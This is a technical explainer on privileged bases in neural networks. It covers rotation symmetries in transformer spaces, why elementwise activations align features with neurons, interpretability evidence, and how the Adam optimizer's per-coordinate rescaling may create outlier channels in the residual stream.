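# Privileged bases in neural networks, and whether efficiency-driven design changes would remove them

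## What it means for a basis to be privileged

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that a neural network's architecture or training process treats differently from other axes in the same space. Each layer holds its intermediate result as a list of numbers, with one axis for each position in the list. In some layers the choice of axes is arbitrary, because an engineer could rotate them to any angle and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the network's output. Other layers apply an operation to each number separately, so the choice of axes affects what they compute.

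The distinction matters most in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. A researcher who asks what each entry of the list stands for needs single entries to differ from arbitrary mixtures of entries. This difference can come from an activation function that acts on each number separately, or from an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that rescales each weight separately. Engineers keep revising both to make networks more efficient to train and use, so an interpretability method that works on today's networks may fail on a later design.

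### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers the layer produces for one input, such as one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. A list of 1,000 numbers is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the coordinate basis is the set of 1,000 axes, one for each number. The network computes one vector from another mostly by matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers, with weights set by training.

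A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the grammatical number of a noun. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in activation space. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. A direction may lie along one axis, so that a single coordinate encodes the feature, or it may spread over hundreds of axes, as the "gender" direction does in the word vectors of older language models.

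A space of d dimensions contains at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has coordinates by using directions that overlap. In the smallest case, a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, stores two features. ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers them, with ReLU(h) returning x₁ and ReLU(−h) returning x₂. Both results are correct whenever at most one feature is present. If each feature independently occurs on 5% of inputs, the two occur together on only 0.25%, so capacity doubles with few errors.

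Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn this solution through training alone. They trained small networks to compress 20 synthetic features of decreasing importance into about 5 numbers and then reconstruct all 20. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the few most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones, at first in opposite pairs like the pair above and then in other geometric arrangements. A version without ReLU never stored extra features, however rare they were. The data were artificial, and the researchers call it very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. Superposition nevertheless explains why one coordinate often responds to several unrelated properties of the input. It can also occur in a space with no privileged basis, since it requires only more features than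 dimensions.

### Rotations and what can absorb them

A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix R, one for which RᵀR is the identity, so reflections count as rotations too. It changes the axes but preserves all lengths and angles. In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

Take the vector x = (1, −1) and a matrix with the single row W = (2, 1). Their product Wx is 2 − 1 = 1. A 45° counterclockwise rotation R sends x to (1.41, 0), and the old weights would now give 2.83. But the rotated weights WRᵀ = (0.71, 2.12) give 0.71 × 1.41 = 1 again. This works for every matrix and every rotation, because (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx, so we can't tell from the network's behaviour which version of the axes it uses.

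ReLU has no weights that could do this. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, it gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The two results differ in direction and length. A later matrix cannot correct the difference for every input. ReLU turns (−2, 1) into (0, 1), but if the input is rotated first, it becomes (−2.12, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). No matrix can then recover (0, 1), because every matrix maps (0, 0) to (0, 0). The only rotations that give the same result before or after ReLU are those that reorder the axes.

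A layer f is rotation-equivariant if f(Rx) = Rf(x) for every rotation R, meaning that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. Dividing a vector by its length is an example. Multiplying by a fixed weight matrix generally isn't equivariant, but it preserves the architecture's rotational symmetry because a different setting of the weights can compensate for the rotation. The architecture gives a space no preferred axes when every operation that reads from or writes to it is either equivariant or has weights that can compensate in this way.

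An optimizer privileges no basis if it is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the gradient rotates the optimizer's step in the same way. If G is the gradient of a weight matrix and U(G) is the resulting change in the weights, this requires U(RG) = RU(G) for every rotation R. Plain gradient descent is equivariant because its step is a constant times G. An optimizer that keeps only the sign of each entry is not. For the gradient (3, 1), its step is along (1, 1), which becomes (0, 1.41) when rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating the gradient first gives (1.41, 2.83), and the step is still along (1, 1). *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on optimizers, also classifies Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, as not equivariant.

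The two definitions together imply that a basis can be privileged only if at least one of three conditions fails: the architecture is indifferent to rotations of the space, the initial random weights favour no direction, and the optimizer is equivariant. If all three hold, a training run in rotated coordinates is, step by step, the rotated copy of a run in the original ones. The final coordinates then have no special status, because any rotated set was equally likely. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, does not break any of these conditions. Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *GaugeQuant* that it depends on the sum of squared weights, which a rotation preserves but a general stretching does not.

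### The spaces inside a transformer block

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a sum. Each layer multiplies the current vector by a matrix to get its input, then multiplies its output by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. One can therefore rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

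Normalization is the exception. Before each layer, transformers rescale the stream's vector to keep its size under control. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, so the division is equivariant. In most models it then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which stretches the space along the axes. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first, which removes the component along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1) and so singles out that direction, but no axis.

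Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out how much freedom remains in choosing the basis. With RMSNorm, two coordinates may mix only if their gains agree in every normalization layer. Sweeney found no such pairs in five public models, so only reorderings of the axes and sign flips are permitted in those models. With LayerNorm, flipping the signs of only some coordinates would change their average, so the only permitted changes are reorderings and flipping all signs at once. In numerical checks on seven models, permitted changes moved the output scores by at most about 0.0001. Independent sign flips on GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, moved them by more than 100.

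This restriction is partly an artifact of how the network is parameterized. Each normalized vector goes straight into a matrix, so multiplying the gains into that matrix restores the freedom to rotate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the corresponding rewriting for LayerNorm, including moving the mean subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. The gains also do little to explain the special coordinates that trained models develop. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained models with one gain for the whole vector, and the special coordinates still appeared.

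The MLP layer clearly has a privileged basis. It uses a matrix to map the stream's vector into a larger space, typically four times as wide, applies an activation function to each coordinate, and projects the result back. A neuron is one coordinate of this hidden vector after the activation function. Many recent models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which computes two projections, passes one through SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), and multiplies the result by the other entry by entry. Bento and Seabra identify two obstacles to rotating the hidden space in this version. SiLU does not commute with rotations, for the same reason as ReLU, and multiplying two rotated vectors entry by entry does not give the same result as rotating their product.

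Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads, and each head multiplies the stream's vectors by three matrices to form a query, a key and a value for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the other's value the head copies. Values pass only through weighted sums and an output matrix, so their axes are arbitrary. Queries and keys matter only through their dot product, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses this to show that they can be transformed by more than rotations. Queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix Λ if keys are multiplied by its inverse transpose, because the two cancel in the dot product. The length of a key vector and the angle between two keys can therefore change without changing the function that the model computes.

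Rotary position embedding, which many current models use, narrows this freedom. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a rate specific to the pair, so that the dot product depends on the distance between tokens. A change of axes must now commute with all these rotations. If every pair has its own rate, Yao and colleagues find that the only changes allowed are rotating and rescaling each pair separately. For a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. The architecture singles out the 32 planes, but the two axes within each plane remain arbitrary.

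| Space | Rotations that leave the model's function unchanged | Does the architecture single out the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one gain per normalization layer or gains folded into the weights | All | No |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with separate gains | Reorderings and sign flips | Only through the gains |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Reorderings, and a flip of all signs together | Only through the gains and the mean subtraction |
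| MLP hidden layer with ReLU | Reorderings | Yes |
| Attention values | All | No |
| Queries and keys, no rotary embedding | All, if both turn together | No |
| Queries and keys, rotary embedding | Turns within each coordinate pair | The pairs, but not the axes within them |

### Two kinds of alignment

The table describes only what the architecture does to the axes. Training can also affect how the network uses them, and two of the resulting phenomena are easy to confuse.

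In the MLP layer, the activation function encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't force them to. A neuron aligned with one feature can activate for that feature alone, and researchers have found many neurons that a person can describe in a few words. Elhage and colleagues stress in their work on toy models that a privileged basis is the minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and that features often fail to align with neurons even when the basis is privileged.

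The residual stream has special coordinates, although we would expect it to have none. Tim Dettmers, who works on compressing language models, reported that a few coordinates, called outlier channels, reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. The leading explanation is the optimizer, and 2023 experiments by Elhage and colleagues provisionally point to Adam.

When features align with neurons, individual neurons have interpretable meanings, and this alignment originates in the network's activation function. Outlier channels are coordinates with unusually large values, and they arise during training in a space where the network's equations barely favor any basis. Changing the optimizer could therefore remove the outlier channels without making the neurons harder to interpret, while a different activation function could disrupt the alignment and leave the outlier channels in place.

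*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses "privileged" in a third sense, unrelated to axes. It treats the direction of a model's own next-token prediction as a privileged reference frame. That direction depends on the text, and a rotation would turn it along with everything else.

### The kurtosis test

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian distribution has kurtosis 3, and excess kurtosis is the amount above 3. For the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues treat the coordinates of one token's activation vector as if they were samples from a distribution, compute their kurtosis, and average it over many tokens.

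The test is based on the idea that in a network with no privileged basis, each feature should point in a random direction. The standard way to pick a random direction is to draw every coordinate from a Gaussian and rescale the vector, so each feature contributes roughly Gaussian coordinates. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so the sum of these contributions should have kurtosis 3.

Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last equals 20. The fourth powers sum to about 999 × 3 + 160,000 = 162,997, an average of 163. The squares sum to about 999 + 400 = 1,399, an average of 1.399, whose square is 1.957. The kurtosis is 163/1.957, or about 83, and nearly all of it comes from the last coordinate.

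A random rotation keeps the vector's length the same but spreads out the 20, which then contributes only about 20/√1,000 = 0.63 to a typical coordinate, less than the ordinary variation. For a vector in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions, the expected kurtosis around zero is 3d/(d + 2), or 2.994 for d = 1,000, whatever the vector looked like before the rotation. The kurtosis of a single rotated vector of this size will still typically differ from 3 by about 0.15 through chance, which is why it is averaged over many tokens.

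A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the coordinate axes differ from random ones, but a kurtosis of 3 does not show that they are like random ones. If every coordinate carried its own feature and the strengths of those features happened to be Gaussian, the kurtosis would be 3 even though the basis was perfectly aligned with the features. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely to matter, because features tend to be rare and rare features have heavy tails. Values below 3 can also be informative. If every coordinate were +1 or −1 with equal frequency, the kurtosis would be 1, and a random rotation would raise it to 3.

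The test also does not show whether a channel is meaningful. A channel that equals 20 on every token gives the same 83 as one that reaches 20 only on French text, although the constant channel carries no information about the input.

Testing whether an axis is meaningful requires comparing it with something outside the vector. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) does this for the residual streams of 12 language models. For each unit of a target (a coordinate of another model, a patch of human brain tissue in a scanner, or a linguistic property such as grammaticality), the researchers found the axis that correlated best with it on some of the inputs and scored that match on the rest. They then repeated the procedure with the model's axes randomly rotated. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original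 axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs. A rotation optimized to match the targets beat the original axes by a wide margin on most of them. The paper adds that an axis can be privileged, in the sense of matching targets better than random axes do, without representing any single feature. In the Pythia models, which have public training checkpoints, the gap was close to zero before training and grew during it, as one would expect if the architecture favors almost no particular axes in the residual stream and training breaks the symmetry.

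*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to point the other way. It compares nine separately trained copies of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and concludes that their residual-stream axes differ, to a first approximation, by a uniformly random rotation. Part of the evidence is that the best-fitting rotation between two copies lies at a distance of √(2d) from the identity matrix, as a random rotation typically does. But a random reordering of the axes lies at almost exactly the same distance, and two networks with strongly privileged axes would still have them in different orders, so the distance alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The matching procedure of de Varda and colleagues ignores order and sign, so it can detect a shared preference that the distance misses. The preference it detects is small enough to be consistent with a rotation that is random to a first approximation.

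## How elementwise activation functions tie features to neurons

An elementwise activation function changes each coordinate of an MLP layer's hidden vector separately. A feature that lies along a single axis passes through the function by itself, while a feature spread over several axes mixes with whatever else those axes carry. This favors aligning features with individual neurons during training. Experiments on image models, small autoencoders and language models confirm this tendency, but they also show that many neurons respond to several unrelated features.

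### Why a feature benefits from its own axis

A ReLU neuron computes ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the layer's input, w is the vector of the neuron's input weights, and b is a constant called the bias. A negative bias acts as a threshold. With b = −0.5, the neuron outputs zero unless w·x exceeds 0.5.

Suppose a layer of two neurons, both with this threshold, represents two features, A and B. A has strength 3 and B is absent, but noise gives B a reading of 0.2. If each feature has its own neuron, the readings (3, 0.2) become (2.5, 0), which removes the noise and keeps most of A.

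Now suppose A lies along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and B along (1, −1)/√2. The same situation gives the readings (2.26, 1.98), which the threshold turns into (1.76, 1.48). Along the diagonals, the threshold reduces A from 3 to 2.29 and leaves the noise in B at 0.2. ReLU causes errors here even without a threshold. If only B is present, with strength 3, the readings are (2.12, −2.12) and ReLU returns (2.12, 0), which measures as 1.5 of B and 1.5 of A, even though A is absent.

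Mixing features can be useful. A neuron that detects A and B together must receive both as inputs. Its output is a new feature, "A and B", which lies along the neuron's own axis.

Thresholds also make superposition affordable. When the directions of different features overlap, a feature that is present produces readings for others that are absent. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues store the features x as Wx and reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Iᵢ is its importance. For inputs in which only one feature is present, with strength 1, the reconstruction error is

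Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The first sum measures how poorly each feature reproduces itself, and the second measures the false readings each feature causes in the others. Without ReLU, positive and negative overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ both add to the error. With ReLU, negative overlaps add no error, and a negative bias also cancels small positive ones.

*Toy Models of Superposition* found, for example, that a network storing five features in two dimensions arranged them as a pentagon when each feature was absent from 90% of inputs. If the five vectors have unit length, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so a linear readout of one present feature would also give nonzero readings for the four absent ones. If the vectors are slightly longer, with ‖Wᵢ‖² = 1.45, and every bias is −0.45, a ReLU readout gives exactly 1 for the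 present feature and 0 for the other four. However, a feature with strength 0.5 then reads only 0.28, and two features that occur together still interfere with each other.

The filter works because the reconstruction has one coordinate for each feature, so ReLU can threshold each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes two opposing pressures on features. The activation function encourages them to align with neurons, while the benefit of storing more features than there are neurons pushes them out of alignment.

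### Which changes of axes survive

A network can tolerate a somewhat larger set of changes than the reorderings that commute with ReLU, because the matrix that undoes a change after the activation need not be the inverse of the one that made it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey et al., 2022) defines the intertwiner group of an activation function σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. Multiplying the weights before the activation by A and the weights after it by the inverse of B leaves the network's function unchanged.

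An elementwise activation function applies the same function to every neuron, so reordering the neurons before applying it gives the same result as reordering them afterward. ReLU also allows rescaling by any positive number d, because ReLU(dx) = d·ReLU(x). For example, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Rescaling by a negative number fails, since ReLU(−x) is zero wherever ReLU(x) is positive. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the complete group of invertible matrices A that satisfy ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for some matrix B. They are the matrices PD, where P reorders the neurons and D multiplies each by a positive number.

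According to *Relative Representations* (2024), the groups of GELU and the sigmoid also contain only products of a reordering and a diagonal matrix. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many language models, does not permit rescaling. Doubling its input from 1 to 2 raises its output from 0.84 to 1.95, a factor of 2.32, but for large inputs the factor approaches 2. No single factor works for every input, so only reorderings remain.

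A space with 1,000 dimensions can be rotated through 499,500 independent angles. An elementwise function such as ReLU removes all of this rotational freedom and leaves 1,000 scale factors, none of which moves an axis. The neurons of a ReLU layer are therefore well defined except for their order and scale. It is reasonable to ask what each neuron represents, but the answer may not be simple, because the symmetry argument concerns the function the layer can compute, not where training puts the features.

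### Neurons in gated layers

In a SwiGLU layer, each neuron is a product of two readings of the residual stream:

hᵢ = SiLU(uᵢ·x) × (vᵢ·x)

The neuron's output is SiLU(uᵢ·x) × (vᵢ·x), where uᵢ and vᵢ are separate vectors of learned weights. The first factor acts as a gate on the second, which is called the value. If uᵢ·x is 4 and vᵢ·x is 3, the output is 3.93 × 3 = 11.8. If uᵢ·x is −4 instead, SiLU returns −0.07 and the output is only −0.2. The gate can shut off a value that contains interference from other features, whereas a ReLU neuron can do this only with a fixed threshold.

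A SwiGLU neuron is harder to describe than a ReLU neuron. A ReLU neuron is either zero or positive, and a researcher can list the inputs on which it is largest. A SwiGLU neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative while its gate is open, and these two cases may correspond to different properties of the input. Its sign is also arbitrary, because multiplying both vᵢ and the neuron's output weights by −1 leaves the model's output unchanged. A neuron that is positive on French text in one version of a model is therefore negative on French text in an equivalent version.

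Removing SiLU from a gated layer to save arithmetic would still leave the layer with preferred axes, because gating multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and that operation depends on the choice of axes. For example, the entry-by-entry product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, −1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), whose product is (0, 0), whereas rotating the original product gives (1.41, 0).

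### How rarity decides whether features share neurons

The compressed layer in the first toy models had no activation function, so its axes were arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to that layer and trained networks with five hidden neurons on ten features. Because such small networks often settle on poor solutions, they trained 1,000 for each setting and examined the one with the lowest error. The features aligned with neurons, and how closely they aligned depended on how often each feature occurred.

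| Chance that a feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| About 50% or more | One feature per neuron |
| About 20–50% | Three features have their own neurons, and three more share two neurons |
| 15% | Two features have their own neurons, and five more share three neurons |
| 12% | One feature has its own neuron, and six more share four neurons |
| About 5–8% | Eight features share all five neurons |
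| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

The codes are regular even when features share neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so at the lowest frequencies each of the ten features can have its own pair, and each neuron belongs to four pairs.

The researchers point out that this experiment has a weakness because its task is to copy the input, which a hidden ReLU only hinders. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network shifts every neuron into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. They therefore designed a second task, computing the absolute value of every feature, which requires the activation function because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training found this solution, using two neurons per feature. With 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron served a single feature when features were always present. Some neurons began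 to mix features when each feature was present about 10% of the time, and at 0.1% all of them were highly mixed.

At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had one large weight for a primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. A researcher who looks only at the strongest activations would conclude that the neuron has one meaning.

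### Rotating a trained image model

In image models, researchers have tested the alignment by rotating a trained layer and checking whether its units become harder to interpret. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues concluded that a network's own axes are no better than random ones for inspecting what it has learned. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The images that most strongly activated a single unit shared a visible property, such as a rounded upper stroke, and so did the images that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer.

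*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this visual judgement with a count. It used images with pixel-by-pixel labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, it compared the image regions that produced the top 0.5% of the unit's activations with the regions labelled for each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions covered. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and each layer was rated by the number of different concepts with at least one detector. The threshold is low, but for units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, human raters judged 71% of the resulting descriptions accurate, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people.

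Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognize scenes. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle. The rotation removed no information, since the rest of the network could undo it and produce the same classifications. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on AlexNet models trained on Places365, another scene dataset, and ImageNet, an object dataset, and found a significant drop in both models.

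The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few extreme images for each direction, and these can look alike even along a direction that has no meaning of its own. A random direction in a 256-unit layer gives each unit a weight of about 0.06, but the largest weight is typically about 0.17. If units usually have activations near 1 and occasionally reach 40, the unit with the largest weight contributes about 7 when it fires strongly, while the other 255 units together contribute about 1. The images that score highest on the random direction are therefore mostly images on which one or a few units fire strongly, so the direction appears to share those units' meaning. Digits also offer few concepts to tell apart. Network Dissection requires the strongest activations across the whole dataset to match a labelled region, and it counts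 each concept only once, so a random direction's resemblance to a few units is less likely to improve the result.

### Changing the activation function

The rotation test shows that a network's axes are special but doesn't identify the cause. Besides its activation function, AlexNet has other components that could favour the axes, such as its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small image patch separately for each unit. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, isolated the activation function's effect by applying tanh, an S-shaped function, along a chosen set of directions instead of the coordinate axes. One network used 48 directions in a space of 24 coordinates. Activations should gather around the new directions if the function is responsible, and around the coordinate axes if those axes are special in themselves.

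Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. To remove other influences, he used gradient descent with momentum and normally distributed initial weights, without normalization or a weight penalty. He examined the compressed layer before any activation function acted on it, so any clustering had to come from what the encoder had learned rather than directly from the function.

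To measure clustering, Bird rotated a cone through the plane formed by two of the preferred directions and recorded the fraction of activation vectors inside it at each angle. The cone extended about 26 degrees on either side of its axis, so it would contain few vectors if they were spread evenly. Before training, the fraction was very low. After training, it peaked when the cone pointed along the preferred directions. In some planes the peak held about 90% of the dataset, while many other planes stayed near zero, so the activations used only some of the preferred directions. Random directions and the ordinary coordinate axes produced no comparable pattern.

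Bird's experiments are the most direct evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, because when Bird changed the function, the directions the activations clustered around changed too. But the networks were small, and clustering shows only that activation vectors lie close to certain directions, not that each direction represents a single feature. Bird found some interpretable directions in the CIFAR network. One separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, apparently by the presence of sky or water. He selected these examples by hand, and other directions showed no such pattern.

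In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the activation function of full language models to try to make more neurons interpretable. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each coordinate by its softmax value, where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1. Large entries suppress smaller ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). SoLU is not elementwise, since every output depends on the whole vector, but it strongly favours vectors aligned with the axes. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU leaves the first almost unchanged and shrinks the second to a quarter of its length. This discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons.

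SoLU alone made the models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it restored their performance to that of ordinary models, up to about 50 billion parameters. For each model size, the researchers then took 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one, and spent one or two minutes judging each without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the neurons from ordinary models were interpretable, compared with about 60% from SoLU models. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference that could easily be chance with samples of 60.

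The added LayerNorm makes this result harder to interpret because it rescales a vector that SoLU has shrunk, so features spread over many neurons can still reach the rest of the network at full strength. The researchers suspect that SoLU made some features easier to see while hiding others in small activations. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the gain may not come from SoLU. In a note added after publication, the researchers became more pessimistic about the test itself. A neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to many things when weakly active, and an activation function designed to sharpen the strongest activations could raise the score without removing that mixture.

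### Neurons in language models

In the SoLU study, about two thirds of the neurons in ordinary models failed a lenient test of interpretability, which suggests that interpretable neurons are a minority in language models. Larger automated surveys found an even smaller share. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each neuron of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A second model then predicted the neuron's activations on text from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Most explanations scored poorly, and OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8.

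A neuron's low score can mean that the neuron is complicated or that the explanation is bad. To separate these possibilities, the researchers looked for directions that were easier to explain. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how they started from random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly explained a direction, then adjusted it to match the explanation better. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, against 0.15 for the neurons in that layer. The explainer could therefore describe some directions in the layer well, but it described the neurons poorly. The comparison is biased toward the directions, because the search optimized the same score that the researchers reported.

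A 2023 post, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, used the same scoring method on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. It compared neurons, random directions and the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. In an MLP layer, the learned directions scored higher than neurons and random directions, while standard statistical methods for finding important directions did no better than neurons. The author concluded that features are "only weakly anchored to the neuron basis".

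The post also shows how the score can mislead. In the residual stream, the coordinate axes scored well above random directions and about as high as the learned ones, mostly because some coordinates stay high throughout a passage, such as one made up mostly of numbers. An explanation like "numbers" can be enough to distinguish these passages from others without predicting which words inside them raise the activation. When the researcher scored the strongly activating passages and the random passages separately, the learned directions scored higher than the axes on both.

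Scores based on correlation are also weak evidence of whether a neuron affects the model's output in the way its explanation implies. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether each neuron activated on all and only the text that OpenAI's explanation described, and whether changing the neuron's value affected how the model treated that concept. Even for the explanations with the highest confidence, error rates were high and changing the neurons had little effect.

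### How neurons can be special and still mix features

A neuron can match a feature far better than a random direction does and still respond to many other features. Elhage and colleagues call a layer partially basis-aligned if each feature is spread over only a few neurons. Suppose a feature lies equally on two neurons in a layer of 1,000. The feature's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of those neurons, but typically only about 0.03 with a random direction. Either neuron is therefore a much better measure of the feature than a random direction. But the layer has 499,500 pairs of neurons, so a single neuron may belong to hundreds of pairs that represent other features. The direction that combines the right two neurons would measure the feature better than either neuron alone.

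This arrangement would produce all the main results. Rotating the layer would destroy most of the matches with labelled concepts, as it did in AlexNet. Many neurons would seem to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. Directions found by optimization or by a sparse autoencoder would score higher than neurons. The toy models may also explain why neurons in image models are often easier to interpret than those in language models. Language has an enormous number of words, names and topics, each occurring in only a small fraction of text, and rare features are the ones that share neurons. Researchers have not tested this explanation by varying the frequency of real features in a large model.

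*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) also argues against studying neurons one at a time on practical grounds. It says that this approach misses whatever a network represents across several neurons, and that nobody has time to examine every neuron in a layer.

These language-model measurements come from models released between 2019 and 2023, all of which used ungated activation functions. They do not establish how many neurons are interpretable in current models, most of which use gated layers. More recent work has found exceptions to the general picture in GPT-2. *Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 neurons in one of the model's MLP layers that a person can interpret individually, without a sparse autoencoder. The paper attributes this to their function, which is to control how the layer processes different kinds of text. It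 also tested an earlier claim, originally about the language model BERT, that single "knowledge neurons" store facts, and found that in GPT-2 the supposed knowledge neurons served this routing function instead.

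## How the Adam optimizer creates outlier channels in the residual stream

No activation function acts on the residual stream, so the mechanism that ties features to neurons cannot explain its outlier channels. The leading explanation is the Adam optimizer, which keeps separate statistics for every weight, so its steps depend on the axes in which the network stores those weights. When researchers replace Adam or run it in different axes, the outliers mostly disappear. Normalization and attention also contribute, and nobody has fully worked out how Adam's rescaling produces a few very large channels.

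### Adam's update

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero and would be too small early in training, so at step t Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. Writing m̂ and v̂ for the corrected values, it then changes the weight by

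−η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight whose gradients are always small takes steps about as long as one whose gradients are large.

Averaging treats all axes alike, but squaring each entry does not. For example, squaring the entries of the gradient (3, 1) gives (9, 1), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (5.66, 7.07). Rotating the gradient first gives (1.41, 2.83), and squaring those entries gives (2, 8). Only rotations that reorder the axes or flip their signs always avoid this mismatch.

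The effect can be large even on the first training step. On that step, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so the update is −ηg/(|g| + ε), and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly η. Suppose d weights have a gradient of total length G. If the whole gradient lies on one axis, only one weight moves, and the step has length η. If the gradient is spread evenly over all d axes, each weight has a gradient of size G/√d but still moves by η, so the step has length η√d, which is about 36 times as long when d = 1,280. Gradient descent would take a step of length ηG in both cases.

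This proves that Adam's steps depend on the axes, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect outlier channels. Adam takes a larger step when the gradient is spread across more coordinates, and its first update to a vector that a layer writes into the residual stream has entries of +η and −η. The kurtosis of such an update is about 1, well below the Gaussian value of 3, so the outliers must develop over many steps.

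### Why elementwise rules cannot be equivariant

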